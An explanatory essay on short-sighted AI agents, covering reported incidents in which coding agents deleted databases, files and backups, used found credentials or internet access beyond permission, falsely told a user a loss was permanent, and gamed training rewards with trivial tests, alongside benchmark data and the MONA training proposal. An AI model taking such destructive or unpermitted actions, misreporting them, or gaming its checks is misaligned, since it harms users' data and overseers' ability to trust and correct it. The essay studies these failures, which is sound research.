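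Both harms seem small in a single run. At a million runs a day, the neglect costs $50 million a day. Without the short horizon, the chance of at least one disaster within a year would be about 31 percent if each run were independent. But copies of the same model are likely to share flaws, so their failures may happen together.

Neglect can also build up without any single event that someone would report. Denton and colleagues describe how training for immediate satisfaction rewards answers that save users effort, even if they lose skills over time. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise. Such a loss is hard to trace to a model's behavior because many other things affect people over a year. Denton and colleagues don't treat training methods as the only cause.

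The loss of the backups is easier to notice, although people may take months to notice it. Once the disk fails, the manager can find out what happened and change the agent's instructions. The agent may have a reason to hide the deletion before 5 p.m., since an honest report could lower its score, but it has no such reason afterward. An agent that seeks power for a long-term goal may gain by hiding its plans for years, so people have less chance to learn from early cases.

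Neglect by a short-horizon agent can do permanent harm. A firm may lose its only copy of a record, or a fish stock may not recover. But after most cases of neglect, people can still stop the agent or give the next one better instructions. If an agent gains enough power to prevent that, people can't correct its later mistakes either. This is the best argument for accepting some neglect. The argument is weaker when the neglect destroys what people need to keep control, such as the logs that show what an agent did.

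The harm a short horizon can do also depends on the job. An agent that looks for bugs in a disposable copy of a program has little to damage, so its developers lose almost nothing by making it short-sighted. If an agent manages a hospital's only patient records, its developers need some other way to protect the records before they give it the same short horizon.

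## Language-model agents that leave lasting damage

The website agent is invented, but real agents have caused similar losses. Since 2025, agents built on language models have deleted company databases, personal files and unfinished work, usually while doing an ordinary coding job. The accounts of these incidents are fairly clear about what the agents did, but much less clear about why. An agent may have ignored later consequences, misread its permissions, misunderstood the system it was working on, or put too much weight on finishing.

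### A database deleted during a code freeze

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building a web app with an AI agent from Replit, a company that lets people make software by describing what they want. The app used a database of business executives' contact details. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, which quotes an interview with Replit's chief executive, Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days. The agent then deleted the entire database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software.

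The agent told Lemkin that the loss was permanent and that Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, could not restore databases. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin later reported that the rollback had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback would reverse.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Fortune (2025) reported that the company began separating each project's development database, used for testing, from its production database, which holds the real data. The company also improved the rollback system and added a mode that lets the agent plan without touching live code.

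The evidence fits a disregarded instruction better than a short horizon. The freeze was already in force, so deleting the database broke the rule immediately, and even an agent that considered only the next minute would have had that reason to stop. A false belief may also have contributed, since the agent was working on development but its action reached real data. Neglect of later costs would be a more likely explanation if the agent had believed before it acted that nobody could restore the data. But it claimed this only afterward, which doesn't show what it expected when it deleted the database.

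### Three machines the user had not named

A second case comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and risks. An automatic monitor found the incident in the company's own use of GPT-5.6 Sol. A user gave the model permission to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software), numbered 1, 2 and 3. The model couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, without asking. It stopped programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code.

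The model later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost, and it stopped when the user objected. OpenAI advised people to supervise the model's coding work, particularly on long jobs, and said that reducing such behavior was a major focus of its research.

The company's general explanation is that the model is too eager to finish and assumes it may do anything nobody has clearly forbidden. That fits this case well. The case also looks like one in which the model shifted a burden to the user, since it saved the time of asking a question and the user may have lost work. But a model with any horizon would have done the same if it wrongly thought it had permission.

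Members of the public reported larger losses from the same model in July 2026. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) collects several of these reports. Matt Shumer, the head of OthersideAI, said the model wiped nearly every file on a Mac during a cleanup task. The developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database when the model ran destructive tests that nobody had requested. In every reported case, the user had given the model full access to the computer, without a sandbox to confine its commands.

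Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding-agent team, gave a technical explanation for the deleted files. Programs find a user's personal folder through a setting called HOME. *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* explains that the agent reused such settings for temporary cleanup commands, which then ran on the user's real folders. The agent was wrong about what the commands would delete, and giving more weight to the future would not have corrected that error. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes a similar mistake involving junctions, which are folders that lead to other folders. A program that clears a junction may empty the folder it leads to. Sottiaux's explanation does not obviously cover Lemos's database. The model chose to run those tests, and it may have thought the database was disposable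 or given no weight to its loss.

### A live database mistaken for a test copy

The clearest case of a false belief also dates from July 2026. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 destroyed a developer's live database after mistaking it for a test version. The model reported the loss as its own error. Backups restored only part of the data. Antipov treats the loss as a consequence of giving an agent unlimited rights, and developers can limit those rights whatever the cause of the error.

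The model's mistaking the database for a test copy explains the damage, since deleting a test copy would have done little harm. It doesn't fully explain why the model failed to check, because an agent that gives no weight to later losses also has no reason to spend a minute checking. The tests for telling neglect from error could show which was responsible, but a single incident is not enough to tell.

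The case most like the website example happened three months earlier at PocketOS, a startup. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that three months of customer data were deleted in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on a Claude Opus model. According to *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), it was doing a routine task when it found a login key in the code, used the key to reach the production database, and deleted the data and its backups.

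The founder, Jer Crane, blamed the makers of the tools, while many people online blamed Crane. The agent itself apologized (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*). An apology is poor evidence of a motive, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of its behavior whether or not the explanation is true. The agent used a key that it happened to find, which suggests that it took too broad a view of its permissions. To call the loss of the backups neglect, an investigator would also need to know whether the agent recognized them as backups and expected someone to need them.

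### How often it happens in developers' tests

Incident reports don't show how often agents leave lasting damage, because people rarely report the jobs that went well. Developers can measure a rate in their own tests, although they choose tasks that are difficult.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that a harmless-sounding request such as "clean the folder" can lead to commands that permanently delete files. It also reports that the company's coding models were more likely to attempt to destroy data when they came across edits that a user had made while the models were working. In response, OpenAI built a test that measures whether a model preserves a user's changes.

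In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol left the user's changes and data intact in 83 percent of test cases, compared with 88 percent for the older GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in the new family, did so in 73 percent. Sol both protected the data and completed the task correctly in only 44 percent of cases, the same as GPT-5.5. In roughly 39 percent, Sol protected the data but did not complete the task correctly. A model can look safe on such a test partly by achieving little, so the share of cases where it does both is more useful.

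The newest figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). OpenAI tested its models in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. It ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when it must stop and get the user's approval.

| Model | Confirmation policy | Destructive actions | Service disruption | All unwanted outcomes |
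|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 2.9% | 0.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 0.0% | 1.0% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.0% |

With the policy, destructive actions fell to zero for every model in the test. A rule like this can work even on an agent that gives no weight to later damage, because the rule applies when the agent acts. The policy did not reduce service disruption, though the numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. A model may recognize more easily that it is about to delete something than that it is about to break something.

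OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work. It kept each earlier conversation fixed and had each model write the next turn, while another model simulated the computer's responses. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra (0.063 percent) and 73 times for Sol (0.135 percent). This category includes deleting cloud data without approval, but also actions such as disabling a monitoring system, so the rates don't measure destructive actions alone. Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6 percent of these runs, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model's reasoning mentioned this possibility, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags.

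The replay ends after a single turn, so a monitor can detect that a model has deleted a folder, but not that someone looks for it a month later. This method will probably miss a harmful change that looks harmless at the time.

In a separate comparison on OpenAI's own benchmark, Astra produced unintended outcomes 89 percent less often than Sol and 74.7 percent less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. These outcomes ranged from deleting data to sharing a dashboard too widely.

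In a similar Anthropic test of destructive actions in production settings, Claude Mythos Preview attempted something destructive in 0.3 percent of cases, according to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reported that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals. The company's broader behavioral audit, which covers about 2,900 investigations per model, also measures reckless tool use, defined as consequential actions that go beyond the request and could have side effects that are hard to reverse.

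Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the successor model, reports that the model was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints. Internal monitoring found that it bypassed safety checks, or launched helper agents without permission checks, in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs. In those cases the model was trying to finish the user's task. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures count different things in different settings, so they do not show which company's models are more careful.

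### Judging damage by whether anyone can undo it

Several benchmarks from outside these companies grade the damage. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) counts an action as reversible if the environment offers a way to restore the earlier state. Drafting an email is reversible because the agent can discard the draft, but deleting a record is not if the system keeps no history. By this definition, the Replit deletion was reversible, even though the agent described it as permanent. The scale also covers whether the effect reaches other people and whether the action gives anyone lasting access. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), which looks for dangerous behavior after innocent requests, also considers reversibility. Closing a program by accident scores 50 out of 100 for severity, while deleting critical files scores 100.

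*InfraBench* (2026) tested agents on the upkeep of computer infrastructure. In logs of 515 trials, reviewers confirmed three destructive file operations, including deleting the live data of one copy of a database and wiping a machine to force it to rejoin its group after a network fault. The agents destroyed what they were supposed to repair, apparently as a shortcut. An engineer might do this when healthy copies exist elsewhere, but it can be disastrous when they don't. Three is a minimum, because reviewers had not necessarily checked every action in the trials they didn't flag.

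Some lasting damage does not involve files. *SEAM* (2026) gives computer-use agents everyday tasks with a hazard they can detect only by combining two harmless facts, such as an allergy recorded in one place and an ingredient listed in another. The study concludes that agents know about the harm and cause it anyway. Even if that rules out ignorance, an agent may fail to connect a fact it knows with what it is doing. The scenarios also do not vary when the harm occurs, so they cannot show whether the agents would have been more careful if it came sooner. BackBench, a benchmark in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), tests how well agents clean up damage that another agent has already done.

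### Pressure to finish

Time pressure alone might explain some of these failures, even if the agents don't neglect the future. Sehwag and colleagues put models under pressure in PropensityBench because safety-trained models rarely pick a harmful tool in a neutral setting. The benchmark's high scores therefore don't show how often models would pick harmful tools in everyday use.

An agent with any horizon may take more shortcuts under a time limit, because safety checks use time it needs for the task. If checking a folder takes ten minutes, an agent with two hours left loses little by checking, but one with twelve minutes left may miss its target. An experimenter could test the effect of haste alone by changing the working time while keeping the harm and the date of the final inspection the same.

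Telling a model to hurry does not always make it take risks, either. In Jarne Ornia and colleagues' coin game, reasoning models told to answer quickly chose the safe coin.

Instructions can also push a model to keep going when it should stop. OpenAI suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol's serious misbehavior rose partly because the model was more persistent than its predecessor at its highest reasoning levels. The effect could be stronger when the standing instructions stressed persistence. In another OpenAI test, where models met a barrier such as a refused login, Sol looked for another way to finish in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent.

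An experiment on Claude Mythos Preview found that less deliberation can also lead to more destructive behavior. Anthropic's researchers strengthened patterns in the model's internal activity linked to particular emotions or traits. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that strengthening peaceful or relaxed states made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Strengthening frustration, or traits such as caution and perfectionism, had the opposite effect.

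OpenAI links the problem to more reasoning and Anthropic links it to less, but the findings could both be right because a model can use extra thought either to assess a risk or to find a way around an obstacle. The Anthropic result suggests that some destructive actions come from failing to pause. An agent that gave later damage no weight would gain little from pausing to consider it, so the result is some evidence that the model gives later damage at least some weight.

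### Permission and false belief

The best experimental evidence on how permission affects agents' behavior comes from simulated hacking challenges run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, and GPT-6 Astra sometimes used it to attack software projects outside the challenge. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly.

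The wording of the permission clearly mattered. But the model's reasoning often addressed what was in scope before it went ahead, so the effect of the wording doesn't show that the model had simply misunderstood its limits. A model that gave enough weight to the harm itself would not have needed the explicit ban.

Astra also often considered that the setting might be a simulation, and the institute could not determine how much this affected its behavior. OpenAI similarly notes that a model may act carelessly because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that its models had acted recklessly in their break-ins during cybersecurity tests and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

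False belief cannot explain every case. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5's internal activity indicates that the model is aware that its destructive or reckless actions are transgressive as it takes them. In one test, the model needed to submit code, but the company had blocked the usual tool for security reasons. The model found a colleague's login token, noted in its reasoning that using it was "ethically questionable", and used it. The breach happened immediately, so a short horizon would not explain it. The model appears to have given too little weight to a rule it recognized.

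### Training environments discarded after grading

The damage may also be explained by how developers train coding agents. The developer sets up a temporary workspace, the agent does a task in it, and a program scores the result by running tests. If the developer then discards the workspace, nobody needs the folders the agent deleted or the services it broke. As long as the tests pass, the damage does not lower the score. Training would then assign the final state of the workspace a value of zero, as the finite-horizon formula does.

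This hypothesis is inferred from the training method and has little direct support. One premise is well documented. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes training codex-1, the version of o3 behind the coding agent Codex, by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks so that it would keep running tests until they passed. In the finished product, each agent works in its own isolated container, a kind of temporary computer. But OpenAI also trained the model to follow instructions exactly and to match the style that people prefer, so passing tests was not the only goal of the training.

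OpenAI's remedy for overwritten edits gives some further support. While training GPT-5.3-Codex, the company added a simulated user who made conflicting changes during the task, and it rewarded the model for not reverting them. The reward within the episode therefore depended partly on preserving someone else's work. If earlier training lacked such a user, it would have given models little incentive to protect other people's edits.

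A false belief could also explain the same evidence. A model that has always worked alone may take an unexpected change for its own mistake and undo it. Training with a simulated user would correct that belief too. OpenAI does not attribute the original tendency to discarded workspaces or to any other particular cause.

After training on thousands of disposable computers, a model may wrongly expect every computer to be disposable. It might then delete a live database that it would have protected had it known someone needed it. Convincing this model that the system is real would help, but would not help a model that had learned to give no weight to what it leaves behind.

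Developers could test the hypothesis by training two copies of a model on the same tasks. For the first copy, they would score each task and discard the workspace. For the second, they would run another job in the same workspace after each task and include that job's result in the task's score. If the hypothesis is right, the second copy should do less damage on unfamiliar systems, even when nobody will inspect them.

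## Code that passes its tests and costs more later

A coding agent's job usually ends when its tests pass, and somebody else maintains the code. That code can work on the day it is finished and still make every later change harder, which is slower damage than deleting a database. Software is the best-measured example of harm that appears after a task ends, because developers record every change and researchers can try making the same later change to different versions of the code.

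### Technical debt

Programmers use the term technical debt for the extra work that code like this causes later. Suppose the website agent has to add sales tax to a shop's checkout, invoices and refunds. It can spend 30 minutes writing one tax function that all three use, or 20 minutes pasting the calculation into each. Both versions pass the tests. But whenever the tax rules change, somebody has to find and edit three copies instead of one. If that takes an extra 15 minutes, the first rule change already uses up more than the 10 minutes the agent saved. If somebody misses the copy in the refund code, customers get the wrong refunds.

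The principal of the debt is the work of replacing the three copies with one function, and the interest is the extra work the copies add to each later change. Some debt is sensible. If the shop will close next month, the copies will cause little extra work.

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes a very small form of technical debt, outdated lines in the files of standing instructions that developers write for coding agents. Until someone corrects such a line, agents waste effort whenever a task leads them to follow it. In all three cases studied, later edits to the file left the old line in place. The wasted effort did not show up in task success, the measure that most evaluations use.

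Training often gives an agent no reason to avoid technical debt. According to the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), methods for training models to write code from a description mostly reward functional correctness, meaning that the code does what it should. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) describes a common setup in which the reward for each attempt depends only on whether the code passes the tests. Under that rule, code with three pasted copies of the tax calculation gets the same reward as code with one shared function, if both pass.

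### What maintainers would accept

Many comparisons of coding agents use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, with tests that check each fix. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines whether the people who maintain these projects would accept the fixes. A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without being told who or what had written them.

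Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR gave them human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a model with 34 percent of its changes accepted scores 50 percent. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automated tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

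Only some of the rejections concern technical debt. The maintainers turned down some changes for poor code quality, but others because they broke something else or did not fix the original problem, which are ordinary errors that the tests missed.

The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would usually revise a change after review. METR expects that better prompting could resolve many of the quality problems. But the maintainers ignored their usual requirement that a change come with its own tests, which made the review more lenient. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

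### Agents that extend their own code

An agent that makes a single fix rarely has to work with the results of its own shortcuts. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 36 programs over a total of 196 stages. At each stage, the agent had to extend its own earlier code to meet a new requirement. It had no memory of the earlier conversation and never saw the tests.

The benchmark measures verbosity, which is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly long-winded, and erosion, which is the share of the program's complexity that sits in very complex functions. A function's cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through it, so each extra "if" adds one. Each function gets a weight:

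weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the total weight of functions with complexity above 10, divided by the total weight of all functions. Suppose a program has one 100-line function with complexity 20, and ten 9-line functions with complexity 2. The large function weighs 200 and the small ones weigh 6 each, so erosion is 200/260, or 77 percent.

None of the 15 models passed every test at every stage of any program. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8 percent of stages. Erosion rose in 77 percent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, adding near-identical branches for each new option.

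Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 human-maintained projects. Average erosion was 0.34 in these projects and 0.68 in the agents' code, and average verbosity was 0.19 and 0.44. Erosion also rose over time in 53 percent of the human projects. It grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' code, but that figure is harder to interpret because each agent step added a whole new feature, while a step in a human project might change only a few lines.

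*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used existing projects instead. Each of its 100 tasks covers a stretch of real development that took people 233 days on average. One agent looks at the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, another changes the code, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times.

The score rewards agents whose code still works well in later rounds. Round i gets a weight of γ^i, where γ is at least 1, so raising γ gives later rounds more weight, the opposite of discounting. Suppose one agent has closed 60 percent of the gap to the finished project at the end of all three rounds, while another has closed 20, then 60, then 100 percent. With γ = 1, both score 0.6. With γ = 2, the first still scores 0.6, but the second scores 0.77.

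Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking something that had worked before. Only two, both Claude Opus models, did so in more than half. On problems the models solved, all 20 scored below the human developers on a standard maintainability index, although 15 scored above them on surface style, such as line length and naming. The models also changed fewer lines than the humans.

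Chen and colleagues suggest that models make the smallest change that meets the immediate requirement. But the prompt told the programming agent to make only necessary changes and not to expand the scope, and it forbade the agent from running tests. The agent may have kept its changes small partly because it was told to, and it may have broken features partly because it could not run tests.

### Whether later work becomes harder

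High erosion is a problem only if it makes later work slower or less reliable. Two studies tested this by giving agents the same follow-up task on human-written and agent-written code.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed the contents of some functions from real projects, had an agent rewrite them, and kept only the versions that passed all the existing tests. The agent then tried to solve a further problem, starting once from its own version and once from the human one. It did worse from its own version in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. It did better in three, although the largest of those gains, 6.2 points, came from only 16 tasks.

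The clearest warning sign in the first piece of code was a change in how it checked its inputs or handled errors. For example, the human version might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version continues with an empty value. No existing test covers the difference, but the next task may depend on it. Such changes accounted for only about a fifth of the failures the researchers examined, and the code's length and complexity did not predict where the agents would fail.

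Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, took sequences of three changes from 50 real projects. Agents attempted each later change twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of their own. Across 1,996 pairs, the results were:

| What the researchers compared | Success on the agent's own code, relative to the developers' code |
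|---|---|
| New task solved | −5.6 points |
| New task solved and all earlier tests still passing | −14.0 points |
| New task solved, when the agent's code already failed earlier tests | −7.6 points |
| New task solved, when the agent's code passed all earlier tests | +2.7 points |

The last row leaves out tasks that the agent's earlier work had already solved, and its margin of error runs from −0.5 to +6.1 points. Agents therefore had no measurable difficulty building on their own code when that code worked. But two thirds of the agents' starting points already failed earlier tests, and agents rarely repaired these failures while doing the next task.

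The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Code in the first study passed the existing tests but could behave differently where no test applied. In both studies, the code's wrong behavior seems to have caused later agents more problems than its tangled structure did. This is some evidence against using complexity scores to measure harm.

But these tests may be too small to show the harm from complexity. Half of the projects that Pan and colleagues used had fewer than about 1,750 lines of code, and debt has little time to build up over three small changes. Neither study had people do the later work, and a person may need an hour to understand a function that an agent can read in a second.

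### Speed and complexity in working projects

In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) looked for these costs in real use. They identified 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a coding tool with a built-in agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They compared each project's changes over time with those in 1,380 similar projects that had not.

Adopters of Cursor added three to five times as much code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. The increase in problems lasted, with warnings from an automatic code checker up 30 percent on average and total complexity up 42 percent. Much of this came from having more code. After adjusting for size, complexity was still an estimated 9 percent higher, but there was no significant increase in warnings.

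In their models, higher complexity is also associated with slower work later. However, complexity would have to triple to cancel the gain from Cursor, so technical debt alone probably does not explain why the gain vanished. Some developers may have stopped using the tool, which the researchers could not observe directly.

A later study had more favorable results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The changes became larger, and features and bug fixes made up a greater share of them. The share of changes that reverted earlier work did not rise.

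Reverting a change means undoing it after it has been merged. Developers usually do this when someone soon notices a problem and undoing the change is easier than fixing it. Changes that crash the site or break the checkout can therefore show up in the reversion rate. If AI had produced a lot of code at the company that failed in obvious ways, the rate should have risen.

Nobody would revert the three copies of the tax calculation, because they work. When the tax rules change a year later, a developer will have to edit all three, and the extra time will appear in the records as ordinary work. Even when a fault is serious, developers who find it late may write a fix rather than revert the change, because other code may depend on the change by then.

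The number of failures can also grow while the failure rate stays the same. If developers revert 2 percent of 1,000 changes and later 2 percent of 2,000, they have 40 failures instead of 20. At the company, the number of reversions per developer grew by an estimated factor of 1.4, more slowly than pull requests, which grew by a factor of 1.8.

He and colleagues found no rise in bug fixes during the two weeks after an AI-written change, although they could match fixes to changes only roughly. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that their measures do not capture defects, incidents or maintainability. They also cite a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues, which found no loss of maintainability when developers later extended code written with AI help.

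At the same company, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that got a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) uses the term "comprehension debt" for working code that enters a system before its developers understand it. Some developers in that study handed bugs back to an agent because they could no longer follow the code. This problem would not show up in reversion rates either.

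### Newer models and instructions to write better code

Newer models are better at maintaining code over long periods. In SWE-CI, they always scored higher than older models from the same company, and the gains were larger for models released in 2026. Code structure has improved less consistently. On SlopCodeBench, average erosion fell from 0.73 for GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT 5.5, but rose from 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Opus 4.7.

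Asking for better code helps. Orlanski and colleagues reran the benchmark with a prompt listing bad habits to avoid, such as needless length and over-engineering.

| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Stages with every test passed | Cost per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Just solve the problem | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | $0.66 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Avoid bad habits | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% | $0.73 |
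| GPT 5.4 | Just solve the problem | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | $0.72 |
| GPT 5.4 | Avoid bad habits | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% | $0.90 |
| GPT 5.5 | Just solve the problem | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | $1.51 |
| GPT 5.5 | Avoid bad habits | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | $1.68 |

The code started cleaner but generally still got worse from stage to stage. It also cost more to write. GPT 5.5 passed every test at 18 stages instead of 29, a drop that may be real or partly due to chance.

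Reminding the agent as it works is more effective. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested four models released in the second half of 2026 or shortly before, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. After each turn that changed the code, a tool gave the agent a list of the changed functions with complexity above 6 and an instruction to simplify them. A control group received the same general instructions at the same moments, but without the list.

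The instructions alone reduced erosion on SlopCodeBench by 0.13 to 0.38, depending on the model. Adding the list removed nearly all the remaining erosion. GPT-6 Luna's erosion, for example, was 0.70 with the instructions alone and less than 0.01 with the list. Correctness did not change detectably for any single model, though a small loss on this benchmark remains possible. The improvement was much smaller in a test on large existing projects.

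Some of the improvement is cosmetic. An agent can lower its erosion score by splitting a long function into pieces, even if the program has as many branches as before. When the researchers moved functions used only once back into the code that called them, only 8 to 18 percent of the difference on SlopCodeBench remained for three of the models. But those models' programs also had 14 to 21 percent fewer branches in total, so the agents had simplified the code somewhat.

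Rewarding quality in training carries a similar danger. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, describes a model that was rewarded only for quality and learned to produce empty code or comments. *Groupwise Agentic Grading* proposes a safer method, in which a grader compares only the solutions that pass the tests, and training gives less credit to the worse ones.

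### Short horizons, weak skill or missing requirements

Weak skill best explains why agents break features. An agent usually gains nothing by failing the hidden tests for its current task, whatever its horizon. Weak skill explains the overgrown functions less well, because the same models could keep most functions small once a tool pointed out the large ones.

For those functions, a simpler explanation is that nobody asked for anything better. The standard SlopCodeBench prompt told agents only to solve the problem and keep track of the software their code depended on. Even an agent that cared as much about next year as about the present might have thought the program was finished, or that the user wanted a quick answer.

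A short horizon would also produce such code. The agent would know that somebody had to extend the program later and could make that easier, but it wouldn't bother because the benefit came after its deadline. If making it easier took extra effort, the messy code would be an offloaded cost. The success of reminders doesn't count against this explanation, because an agent that gives no weight to the future can still follow an instruction for an immediate reward.

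An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same model the same first task, tests and working time under three conditions. In the first, the prompt does not mention later changes. In the second, the prompt describes the changes that will follow, but the agent's score is final before anyone makes them. In the third, the prompt describes the same changes in the same words, and the score also depends on how well they go.

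| Main cause of the poor code | Later changes not mentioned | Mentioned, but made after the final score | Mentioned, and counted in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Weak skill | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Nobody asked for quality | Poor | Good | Good |

Some human developers and a second agent, the same one in every trial, should make the later changes. The researchers would then judge the first agent's code by how long the changes take and whether they work, so splitting functions into pieces would help only if it made the code easier to change. Chapados and colleagues call for a benchmark with long sequences of change requests, which could supply the later changes.

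The model would also have to believe what the prompt tells it about scoring. The test proposed for discarded workspaces avoids this problem by training one copy of the model with a later job counted in the score and one without. Such training might teach a copy to write better code, so researchers should then ask both copies directly for maintainable code. If both can produce it on request but only the copy whose score counted the later job does so unasked, skill is unlikely to explain the difference.

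## Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

Counting a later job in an agent's score gives the agent a reason to leave good code behind, but the longer horizon also gives it more reason to gain power. Some researchers therefore propose keeping the horizon at a single step and having an overseer judge the long-term effects. The agent tries only to get a good score for its current action, and the overseer gives higher scores to actions that seem likely to turn out well later.

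The idea goes back to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who described "approval-directed agents" in 2014. Such an agent takes the action it expects a particular person would rate most highly after thinking it over. *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") draws on this proposal to develop a training method.

### The term that disappears

An agent in state s is choosing an action a. The two kinds of training push it to maximize different sums:

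Ordinary training: r(s, a) + expected total of all later rewards

MONA: r(s, a) + A(s, a)

In the first line, the expected total at step t is the expected value of γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + …, up to the last step of the episode. MONA replaces this term with A(s, a), the overseer's approval. This is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, made without seeing what the action leads to.

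Suppose the website agent first clears the disk and then installs the site. Under ordinary training, the reward for a working site also reinforces the way the agent cleared the disk. Under MONA, that reward reinforces only the installation step, and the overseer's rating at the time determines the reward for how the agent cleared the disk.

*MONA* proves that when an agent trained this way chooses an action, it can gain by influencing its present state, its present reward and the overseer's present approval, but not by influencing any later state or reward. An agent under ordinary training can also gain by influencing later states and rewards.

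In some existing training methods, called process supervision, developers rate each step of a task. But if training adds these ratings together, an agent may still accept a poor rating at one step to get better ones later. MONA prevents this because no step gets credit for later ratings.

### Easy tests and a hidden code

The researchers tried the method on two tasks with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. Each task had two steps. Both kinds of training used the same scores and differed only in whether the score for the second step affected what the model learned about the first.

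In the coding task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. The program's score depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed, with a penalty for length.

After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model had learned to make the tests trivial. For a sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. Later it wrote programs that returned a fixed value. The model trained with MONA wrote more varied tests and called Python's sorting function. It earned less reward in training but did better on high-quality tests not used in training.

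The setup was somewhat artificial. Gemini could already solve such problems, so the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, to leave room for improvement through training. They think this subtly affected what the model explored and learned.

In the loan task, the model summarized an application and then accepted or rejected it on the basis of the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers had built the data so that the right answer matched the applicant's nationality every time, but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70 percent of the time. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average without using nationality was

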